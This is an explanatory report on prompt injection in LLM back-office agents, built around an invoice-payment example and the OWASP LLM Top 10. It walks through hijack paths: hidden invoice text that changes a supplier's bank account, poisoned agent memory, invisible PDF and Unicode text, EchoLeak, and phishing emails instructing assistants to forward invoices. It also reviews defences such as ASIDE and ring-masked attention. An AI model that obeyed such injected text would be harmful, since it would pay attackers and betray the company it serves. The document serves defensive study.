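# Prompt injection and input sanitisation in LLM back-office tools, with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications

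## Office agents, prompt injection and the OWASP list

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model will read alongside its proper instructions, and the model treats that text as instructions too. In a chatbot, the result may be a rude or false answer. The stakes are higher in a company's back office, where programs now use language models to read invoices, emails, CVs and support tickets, and then to update records, book payments and write replies. Many of those documents come from outside the company, and anyone who can email the accounts department can give the model text to read.

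Input sanitisation, the defence web developers will find most familiar, means checking, shortening, cleaning or rejecting text before the model reads it. It stops only some injections, so companies also check what the model writes and limit what it can do.

### How an LLM agent works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes which token, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one, is likely to come next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, developers usually train a model first to predict the next token across a vast amount of internet text, then on good answers that people have written, and then on people's comparisons of rival answers. The later stages make the model respond to requests instead of just continuing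 text.

A company that builds on such a model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that usually goes ahead of everything else. For accounts work it might set out that the model handles supplier invoices, pays only against an open order and keeps its emails short. The system prompt is one item in the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one step. Descriptions of the available tools go in there too, along with the user's request and whatever documents the task involves, and all of it forms a single sequence. (Engineers also use "context window" for the maximum length of that sequence.)

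A model by itself only produces text, so developers make it useful for office work by giving it tools. The model requests a tool through a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and gives a value for each of its fields. Ordinary software carries out the call, such as a database lookup or a payment, then adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Earlier steps stay in the context window and serve as short-term memory, so a sentence from an email read at the second step is still there at the fifth, when the model requests a payment.

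### One invoice, from inbox to payment

Take a company that has handed the routine part of paying its suppliers to an invoice agent with five tools.

| Tool | What the model fills in | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Which messages to fetch | Returns the text of the messages and their attachments |
| Look up a supplier | Supplier's name or number | Returns the supplier's record, with open orders and the bank account on file |
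| Change a supplier's bank details | Supplier number, new account | Overwrites the account on file |
| Schedule a payment | Supplier number, invoice number, amount, date | Queues a transfer to the account on file |
| Send an email | Recipient, subject, text | Sends the message from the company's address |

The first two tools only fetch information. The other three change something outside the model. In the simplest version of the agent, the software carries out each call without human approval. The payment tool has no field for an account number, because the money always goes to the account in the supplier's record.

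Suppose a stationer called Northfield Paper emails an invoice for 40 boxes of paper at €46 each, €1,840 in all, payable within 30 days. The email starts the loop. The context window now holds the system prompt, the five tool descriptions and the task of dealing with new mail, all written by the company. The model produces a call to read the inbox, and the software fetches the message, extracts the text of the attached PDF and adds both to the context window. From here on the model is also reading untrusted text, meaning any text that someone outside the organisation could have written or changed.

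The model next calls the supplier lookup with the name on the invoice. The record shows an open order for 40 boxes at the same price and a bank account that matches the one on the invoice, so the model has no reason to use the tool that changes bank details. It then requests a payment with Northfield's supplier number, the invoice number, the amount of €1,840 and a date four weeks away. The payment software queues the transfer and returns a confirmation. In a fourth call, the model emails Northfield the payment date. It then writes a closing note with no tool call, and the loop stops.

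Nothing in this run was hostile, but the agent took direction from the supplier's document throughout. It took the amount and the deadline from the invoice. Many suppliers also ask customers to quote a reference number with the payment, and a good clerk does so. An agent that ignored everything suppliers asked for would be useless for the job.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

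In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treating the model's response as though a firm boundary had separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary because of how they process text.

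In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the hostile instruction. At the company above, an employee might use the agent's chat box to try to make it ignore the rule about open orders. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read during its work, and doesn't need access to the agent. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application.

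NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker needs query access, meaning the ability to submit text to the model, while an indirect attacker needs control over a resource, such as a document or web page, that the system will take in as it runs. For an invoice agent, that resource can be any email to the accounts address, so the sender does not have to break into anything. An invoice could include a sentence asking for the supplier's bank details to be changed. If the model acts on it, the company's next payment for goods it has received goes to the attacker.

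Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks, though people often call both jailbreaking. Willison's definitions, preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish them by target. Jailbreaking tries to get past the safety filters built into the model itself, for instance to obtain an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and Willison uses the term only when the application combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else.

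The distinction matters here because a request to change a bank account or schedule a payment may not trigger any safety filter. Such requests are part of the agent's daily work, so even a model that no one could jailbreak might still pay the wrong person.

Standards bodies have also confused jailbreaking with prompt injection. OWASP's 2023 version of *LLM01* gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. An earlier edition of NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning counted jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. By March 2024 the confusion was common enough that Willison (2024) wrote a separate post about it. NIST's 2025 edition puts both under a broader heading, direct prompting attacks. Older test results for "prompt injection" may therefore measure how often a model gave forbidden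 answers, and a company can learn little from that about the safety of its payments.

### How the problem got its name

Preamble, an AI security company, made the earliest dated report of prompt injection. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces an email of 3 May 2022 in which the company informed OpenAI of the weakness, which it had found while using OpenAI's GPT-3 to classify text. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble sent further examples the next day and kept the matter private until 22 September. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives the same order of events, in which Jon Cefalu reported the weakness confidentially in May and Riley Goodside disclosed it publicly in September.

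Goodside's examples, published on 11 September 2022, showed GPT-3 being told to translate a sentence into French and instead following a command inside the sentence. The attack still worked after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, a long-standing attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor enters text that a carelessly written program pastes into a database command, and the database runs the text as part of the command. Developers were building GPT-3 applications in much the same way, by joining strings.

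On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers were soon using prompt injection to dictate its replies, including threats. A bot that can only post replies can do little harm beyond embarrassing its owner.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this kind of attack, the attacker never contacts the model but plants text where somebody else's application will pick it up. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools, test applications they had built, and Bing's chat service, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They adapted existing classifications of cyber threats to sort the possible harms into six groups: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and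 loss of availability.

Two of the scenarios that Greshake and colleagues describe are close to an invoice agent's situation. In one, a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, gathers private data and emails it out. In the other, an email program that can read and send messages forwards the injected text to more recipients, as a computer worm would. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to running a stranger's code on a computer, and found that effective defences were lacking at the time.

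### The OWASP list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that began in 2001 and works on software security through open community projects. One of these is a well-known list of the ten main risks in web applications. OWASP's GenAI Security Project keeps a similar list for applications built on language models. According to the revision history in OWASP (2024), the first version came out on 1 August 2023, a revision followed that October, and the edition labelled 2025 appeared on 18 November 2024. The current edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

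OWASP ranks the entries mainly by a vote of practitioners, which it now weighs against a record of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first for the third time running. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition in September, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advised security teams to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

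Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide, sets the ten entries beside their places in the previous edition:

| Identifier | Title | In short | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | LLM01 |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data getting out through an unauthorised channel | LLM02 |
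| LLM03:2026 | Excessive Agency | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | LLM06 |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply Chain | Compromised models, data or components from third parties | LLM03 |
| LLM05:2026 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with training data or with the model | LLM04 |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or disrupts the service | LLM10 |
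| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | Credible but wrong output that people or software act on | LLM09 |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | Disclosure of text meant for the model and not for users | LLM07 |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer that finds documents for the model | LLM08 |
| LLM10:2026 | Improper Output Handling | Other software using the model's output without checking it | LLM05 |

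In the OWASP list, "hidden context" includes system prompts, developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information, according to an SC Media summary produced with OWASP's project. Another title refers to vectors and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. They let software search a company's documents by meaning and give the closest matches to the model.

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first released in December 2025 and numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Both lists apply to an invoice agent. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools and with memory that lasts between sessions.

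The numbers on the LLM list can change between editions. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so an audit finding marked only "LLM06" could concern an agent with too much power or one that runs up bills. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, eight entries moved between the two editions, and one of them, System Prompt Leakage, was also renamed Hidden Context Exposure. OWASP's full identifiers avoid the confusion by including the edition year, as in LLM06:2026. The edition year does not always match the publication date, so a document from December 2024 may already use the 2025 numbers.

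## Why a model may obey text it was only asked to read

An invoice agent has to read a supplier's text before it can pay the supplier, and the model processes that text in the same way as the company's instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers fixed by sending commands and data separately. Researchers are still looking for a comparable fix for language models.

### One sequence of tokens

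Developers usually pass text to a model as a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as system, user or tool. Before the model runs, software joins the messages and their labels into one sequence of tokens. The company's instructions and a supplier's email are then parts of the same sequence, and the labels that distinguish them are themselves tokens in it. According to *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), even an advanced coding agent is still a chat model that exchanges messages with users, tools and itself in a single stream.

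The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The word "pay" has the same starting vector in the system prompt as in an invoice. The model then updates these vectors layer by layer, and at each layer every token takes in information from the tokens before it. Engineers call this step attention. How much token i takes from token j depends on a score:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

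Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the model computes from the two tokens' current values, and d is the length of those vectors. A higher score gives token j more influence. As Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need*, the formula has no term for where either token came from. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last vector in the sequence, which by then contains information from both the system prompt and the invoice.

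Developers train models to follow the system prompt and to treat tool results as information, and the role labels help with that. The model learns a tendency to do this, but nothing in the computation enforces it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels affect the way a model represents text internally. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal vectors which role it has assigned to a token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text under five different labels, so that the probes could not rely on differences in wording. Then they took text in the style of user messages from 200 real conversations and labelled it as tool output. The text's style outweighed its label in four models, with the probes giving "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%.

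The probe scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 test attacks on an agent, the success rate was 2% when the injected command had the lowest "user" scores and 70% when it had the highest. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones may distinguish between roles better.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

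Suppose an ordinary program looks up a supplier's bank account by joining strings:

```
"SELECT iban FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the name is Northfield Paper, the database receives a sensible command. If someone enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the database receives this:

```
SELECT iban FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The first quotation mark in the input closes the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every supplier's account.

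In a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the name separately:

```
SELECT iban FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command while the placeholder is still empty. It has to search one table and compare one column with one value. The command is already fixed when the value arrives, so the database compares the whole string, quotation marks included, with the names in the table and finds no match. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that with queries written this way, the database distinguishes code from data whatever the user enters. Even in SQL, though, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. For those, OWASP recommends a list of permitted names or a redesign of the query.

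Developers often write a prompt template with a placeholder for the document, but software fills the placeholder before the model runs, which recreates the joined string. Sending the document as a separate message also produces a single sequence of text. The model works out what to do from all the text at once, so it has no earlier stage at which to settle which instructions to follow. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its guidance on AI security, states that agents have nothing equivalent to a parameterised query.

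The work itself is a further obstacle, because an invoice agent has to act on what an invoice means, whereas a database can compare a supplier's name without acting on its meaning. The agent should let the document set the amount, the due date and perhaps the payment reference, but not the bank account, even though all of these appear in the same kind of sentence.

### The confused deputy

David C warns that developers who think of prompt injection as another SQL injection may expect a complete fix, and suggests treating it as a confused deputy problem instead. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff gave the compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, permission to write to a system directory so it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name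 a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, and Hardy found that it had no way to specify which to use for a particular file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their debugging output instead of a file name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file.

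Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, say that indirect prompt injection closely resembles the confused deputy problem, because an attacker who cannot reach a company's files or tools gets the agent to use its own access to them. David C goes further and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did, but David C argues that a company can only make a model's confusion less likely and less harmful, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

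Hardy's solution, capabilities, could keep the invoice agent away from files and accounts unrelated to its work. But the example company lets the agent update suppliers' bank details, because suppliers do sometimes change banks, and the model decides from the text when to do so. An attacker can therefore trigger an update using only the permissions the agent is meant to have.

### Whether training could create a boundary

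David C writes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection. One reply is that they could train models not to confuse text they were asked to read with instructions.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained model might resist an injected command. It might identify the text as coming from a tool and so follow no command in it, which would also work against new attacks. Or it might match the text to attacks seen in training, which fails once an attacker finds a new form. They conclude from their probe results that current defences rely mostly on matching known attacks.

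In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) give a three-step mathematical argument that no amount of training can guarantee that a model will treat untrusted text consistently. They ask only that the model make the same decisions about refusing requests, using tools and writing to memory when two pieces of untrusted text mean the same thing.

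- The model has to infer from its internal vectors whether text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible classifier errs at a rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of vectors have the same distribution to 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, the classifier is wrong 5% of the time.
- Through attention, untrusted text contributes to the same vectors from which the model computes its decisions.
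- People can write one request in endlessly many ways, and training covers a finite number of them. Good behaviour on those examples does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The argument depends mainly on the third step, which would apply to almost any learned system. This step rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often a model will fail. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, two models refused the harmful requests in all five kinds of injection tested, although the injected text did change the wording of the replies. The property is also weaker than what an accounts department needs, because an agent that changed the bank details whenever an invoice contained a request to do so, in any wording, would fully satisfy it.

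### Models with a built-in separation

Another reply is to change the model itself, and computer hardware offers a precedent. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to send data that the machine would run as code. In 2003 the chip maker AMD introduced a way to mark areas of memory as non-executable. As Pant and colleagues recount, attackers got around it by reusing code already in memory, much as a hijacked agent misuses its legitimate tools. Still, the hardware gained a boundary that its original design lacked.

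Pant and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover models with an equivalent boundary, such as separate processing paths for instructions and data, attention that blocks certain connections, or software outside the model that decides which actions to allow. Researchers published several designs of the first two kinds, or close to them, in 2025 and 2026.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that marks data from the start. The software splits each data token's starting vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors, so "pay" in an invoice has a different starting vector from "pay" in the system prompt. An attacker cannot forge the mark by writing text, because the application decides which tokens to rotate.

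Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They then placed an unrelated command either among the instructions or in the data, and scored each model on whether it carried out the command only when it was among the instructions. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary models with the same training. On four benchmarks of indirect prompt injection, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation their theorem requires, but many attacks still worked. ASIDE reliably marks which tokens are data, but the model still has to learn how to respond to the mark. The tests also covered only single exchanges, while an agent works through many steps.

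An older method, ISE, marks data tokens by adding a learned vector to them, but Zverev and colleagues found that its advantage had mostly disappeared by the later layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) proposes adding the mark again at every layer. In an 8-billion-parameter model with three privilege levels, this adds only about 400,000 parameters.

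Su and colleagues give each role its own stream and have the model read and write all the streams in parallel. They report better resistance to prompt injection. But each token can draw on every earlier token in every stream, so the supplier's text still influences the stream where the model writes its tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a wall. Their design sorts tokens into four "rings": the system prompt, the model's own output, user input or other permitted content, and untrusted outside content. It then adds a term to the attention score:

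score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(ring of i, ring of j)

The extra term, B, starts at a large negative number where the model's output or the user's text would draw on untrusted content, and at zero elsewhere. Subtracting 10 from a token's score, for example, divides its weight by about 22,000 before the model rescales the weights. The design kept attack success rates at or below 0.03% for three kinds of attack absent from its training, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues switched B off, the rates rose to between 12% and 98%. Two attacks that they optimised with full access to one model succeeded less than 2% of the time with the design in place, compared with about half the time without a defence.

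The drawback, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model can barely read anything in the untrusted ring. In their training examples and the matching test set, the harmless document was labelled "permitted" and only the inserted attack was labelled "untrusted". An accounts department cannot label an invoice that way, because it doesn't know which sentence is the attack. If it puts the whole invoice in the untrusted ring, the model loses the amount and the due date, and if it uses the permitted ring instead, the protection does not apply.

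*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can take information from untrusted content without letting that content change its goals, permissions or tool policies. The invoice agent needs such a model, and none of these designs yet provides one. David C's word "inherently" fits models that read everything in one stream, but the evidence does not show that it applies to every model researchers might build. The experiments show that a reliable record of where text came from is achievable, but letting a document supply facts without directing actions is harder.

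### How a hijack moves through the agent

An attacker might send the accounts department an invoice in Northfield's name that also asks for the supplier's bank details to be changed. When the agent reads the inbox, the text of the invoice enters the context window. This is still safe if the model treats the request as information to report.

The hijack begins with the next text the model produces. Many models write a short plan before calling a tool, and that plan might now be to update the bank details, schedule the payment and confirm by email. The plan enters the context window as the model's own output, and later steps build on it. The attacker's request now appears twice, once in the invoice and once in the plan.

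The model then calls the tool that changes bank details, with a real supplier number and a well-formed account number. The software that carries out the call receives a valid request from a program with permission to make it. It has no record of which sentence prompted the request, so it overwrites the account on file and returns a confirmation.

This result goes back into the context window. If the model now looks up Northfield again, the account on file matches the one on the invoice. The same comparison would have exposed the fraud a moment earlier, but now it makes the invoice look legitimate. The model schedules the payment, and the payment tool works as designed and sends the money to the account on file.

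In a chatbot that only summarised invoices, the same mistake would have put a wrong sentence on a screen, where a clerk might have noticed it. The agent's mistake changes other systems, and those changes remain after the model stops. David C therefore advises companies to judge the possible harm as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

### Text that remains after the session

The software can clear the context window when the loop ends, but the changed bank account stays in the supplier's record. The agent could still pay the attacker when it processes the next genuine Northfield invoice, even though that invoice may contain no hostile text.

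Stored text can also carry the instruction into a later session. OWASP calls this stored injection, where hostile text sits in a database, a shared document or a search index until an agent retrieves it. The original email may still be in the inbox when the agent looks up past correspondence with Northfield. If the company has given the agent a memory or a notes field, the model may also have saved a summary such as "supplier has moved to a new bank". A month later, in a new session, the model reads that note as part of the company's records, with no sign that it came from an outsider's email.

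Instructions can spread between agents in a similar way. OWASP describes attacks in which an agent with few permissions sends a request to one with more. An agent that only sorts incoming mail could pass the bank-change request to the agent that maintains supplier records, which would then receive it from another agent inside the company's system.

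## How hostile text enters business documents

To get Northfield Paper's bank details changed, the attacker only had to email an invoice. Office agents also read many other sources, and outsiders can add text to most of those sources, directly or through an employee who copies their words.

### Who can write to each source

| Source | Who can write to it | Why staff may not see what the model reads |
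|---|---|---|
| Email body | Anyone who has the address | The mail program shows a formatted version, and the agent may read the message first |
| Attachment or PDF invoice | The sender | The file can contain text that appears on no page |
| CV | The applicant | A recruiter may look only at a score or summary |
| Support ticket | Any customer, or anyone who can open the web form | Software often sorts and shortens tickets before staff open them |
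| CRM note (an entry in the customer database) | Sales and support staff, who often paste in a customer's words | The note appears under a colleague's name |
| Shared file | Everyone with editing rights, sometimes including contractors and suppliers | People open the page they need, while software may also read comments and hidden sheets |
| Retrieved record | Whoever filled in the field | Search software adds the record to the context window without showing it to anyone |
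| Agent memory | The agent, from anything it has read | Few people ever open the saved notes |

Email is the most exposed of these. Brian Downey of the security company Barracuda Networks told BizTech (2026) that AI assistants now read, summarise, route or act on messages before an employee has reviewed them in full. The sender can also invent the earlier messages quoted below an email. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, describes fraudsters who obtain a genuine old invoice, put in their own bank details and send it with a made-up thread. An agent that checked the thread for a manager's approval would find a forged one.

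Other sources look internal even when an outsider wrote the words. For example, the payer chooses the description on a bank transfer, as Vissers and Van hamme (2026) point out in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Sublime Security warns in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* that shared drives and knowledge bases have the same weakness.

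Copying hostile text makes its origin harder to trace. If a clerk pastes a paragraph from a fake Northfield email into a CRM note, the database records the clerk as the author of the text. The agent's saved notes lose their source in the same way.

Public cases involving agent memory are scarce, but coding tools offer a close parallel. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* describes a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, that let text hidden on a web page rewrite the agent's saved configuration and run code on the developer's machine. Kiro's approval prompt should have prevented the attack but did not. A configuration file is not quite a memory, but an agent uses both again in later work.

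### What people see and what the software extracts

A clerk sees an invoice as it appears on the screen, but the agent often works from text that another program has extracted from the file. The screen display reflects the text's colour, size and position, and whether anything covers it. A simple extraction program collects the characters and ignores most of that.

A PDF is largely a list of instructions for placing characters and shapes on the page. Words in the same colour as the background, or underneath a picture, are invisible to the clerk, but an extraction program can still extract them as ordinary text. PDFs can also have layers that the viewer switches on and off, and the program may read a layer that is off. Metadata stored with the file, such as its title, author and keywords, reaches the model only if the company's software passes it on.

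A scanned invoice is a photograph of a page, and scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text so that people can search and copy it. The clerk reads the photograph and the extraction program reads the text layer, but the file format doesn't require the two to match.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters that most fonts do not draw. Microsoft (2026) explains that a string can therefore contain a message that people cannot read but that any software that receives the text can process. GitHub (2025), the code-sharing site, now displays a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text, because code can appear one way and be interpreted another, "especially by AI".

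Images such as logos, stamps and screenshots may contain words that a clerk can read but a text extractor misses. Those words also reach the model if it accepts images or if the company uses optical character recognition to turn pictures of letters into text.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how the method of extraction affects whether models follow injected instructions. They took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on both the page's HTML code and a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% on the full server response. Plain text loses the styling and comment marks that show a sentence was hidden, so the injection looks like part of the page.

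The longer forms also overflowed some models' context windows. Errors affected 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the full-response runs, so some models avoided the attack only because they failed at the task. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because only 3.5% of its runs had errors, and the attack still succeeded less than a third as often as it did with plain text. An invoice agent that receives only the words extracted from a PDF may lose the same kind of clues.

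Hidden text can be harmless. Web pages contain descriptions of images for blind readers, and marketing emails often contain an invisible preview line. If no employee reads the invoices, an attacker can also put a hostile request in visible text.

### EchoLeak, an attack that worked in the laboratory

The best-documented case of prompt injection in a widely used office assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which uses a user's emails and files to answer questions. Itay Ravia of the research group Aim Labs described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to open a link or attachment. The attacker sent an email containing instructions, and Copilot could then pass data from the victim's session to the attacker. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, the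 attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter and two other protections.

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it promptly, but Microsoft took nearly five months to fix it, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June. Aim told SC Media that the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3 (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers did not need to act.

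Researchers fooled a real product, but there is no known victim. On 14 June, three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record.

### Phishing emails with two readers

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 Barracuda described a campaign that addressed the employee and the employee's AI assistant in the same message. The sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation.

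The email had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and opening it would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained a hidden instruction that could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent in its summary, in case the employee had overlooked it. Barracuda gave no figure for the size of the campaign. Mascellino mentions no assistant that complied, so this counts as an attempt.

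Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises it. The instructions were to list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority action in the summary, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. The assistant needs no access to payments, because the employee trusts the summary and sends the money. In another Barracuda example, a CV contained hidden instructions for a screening tool to give it a score of 10 out of 10. Mascellino does not report an outcome for either example.

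Two weeks later, Sublime Security observed a campaign even closer to the work of an invoice agent. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails, sent on 22 October, carried invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. Most went to financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts. The senders posed as the target company's chief executive or co-founder, added fake reply chains and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

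All of that was ordinary invoice fraud. The new part was an invisible instruction telling any email agent to forward the message, with its PDF, to an address at the target company that appeared to belong to accounts payable. Just by forwarding the email, without making a payment or changing a record, the agent could have put the fraudulent invoice into the normal payment queue, where staff expect to find invoices. The email would also have come from a colleague's mailbox.

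Sublime tested the message on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent expects the method to spread as more companies let agents act on email, but does not report any working agent forwarding the invoice. Sublime tested only how the models responded to the text, without a company's tools and permissions.

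### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Nobody has published a comparable count for company inboxes.

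Researchers confirmed 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 web pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages came from only 285 hosts. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. About 87% of the injections were invisible to people, most of them in parts of a page that browsers never display.

The injections had these aims, with some counted under more than one:

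| Aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | Produce junk text |
| Protect data | 4,093 | Do not reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | Give a telltale reply that a person would not |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Praise a product or cite a particular source |
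| Extract data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and many were trying to keep automated readers off their material. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of all cases. Payment fraud does not appear among the aims. The injections closest to back-office work were 48 attempts to promote job candidates and prompts that appeared to target customer-support agents.

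These figures are a lower limit even for the web, because a search for known phrases misses new wording and may miss other languages. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and give ordinary crawlers a clean page. The survey excludes private email, so nobody can estimate from its rate of one page in 124,000 how many invoices contain hostile text. The number may also have grown since. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

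### Few attacks, or few records

Several people who look for these attacks professionally have found little. In spring 2026, before the invoice campaign, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security called injection against mailbox agents "mostly proof of concept". The blunt commands reported in headlines made up less than 1% of what they saw. More often, attackers padded a phishing email with hidden harmless text, such as an old sportswear newsletter, so that an AI-based spam filter would classify it as safe. Wescott told IT Brew of a few dozen such cases in one week, but said, "We did not see it work". In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection.

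Microsoft searched its customers' email for hidden instructions to AI assistants, using a detector for one family of invisible characters. Detections rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day because of a loan-themed phishing campaign. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to get them past filters, and Microsoft found no such instructions in the messages it sampled. Most of the earlier detections had come from security products and from researchers running tests.

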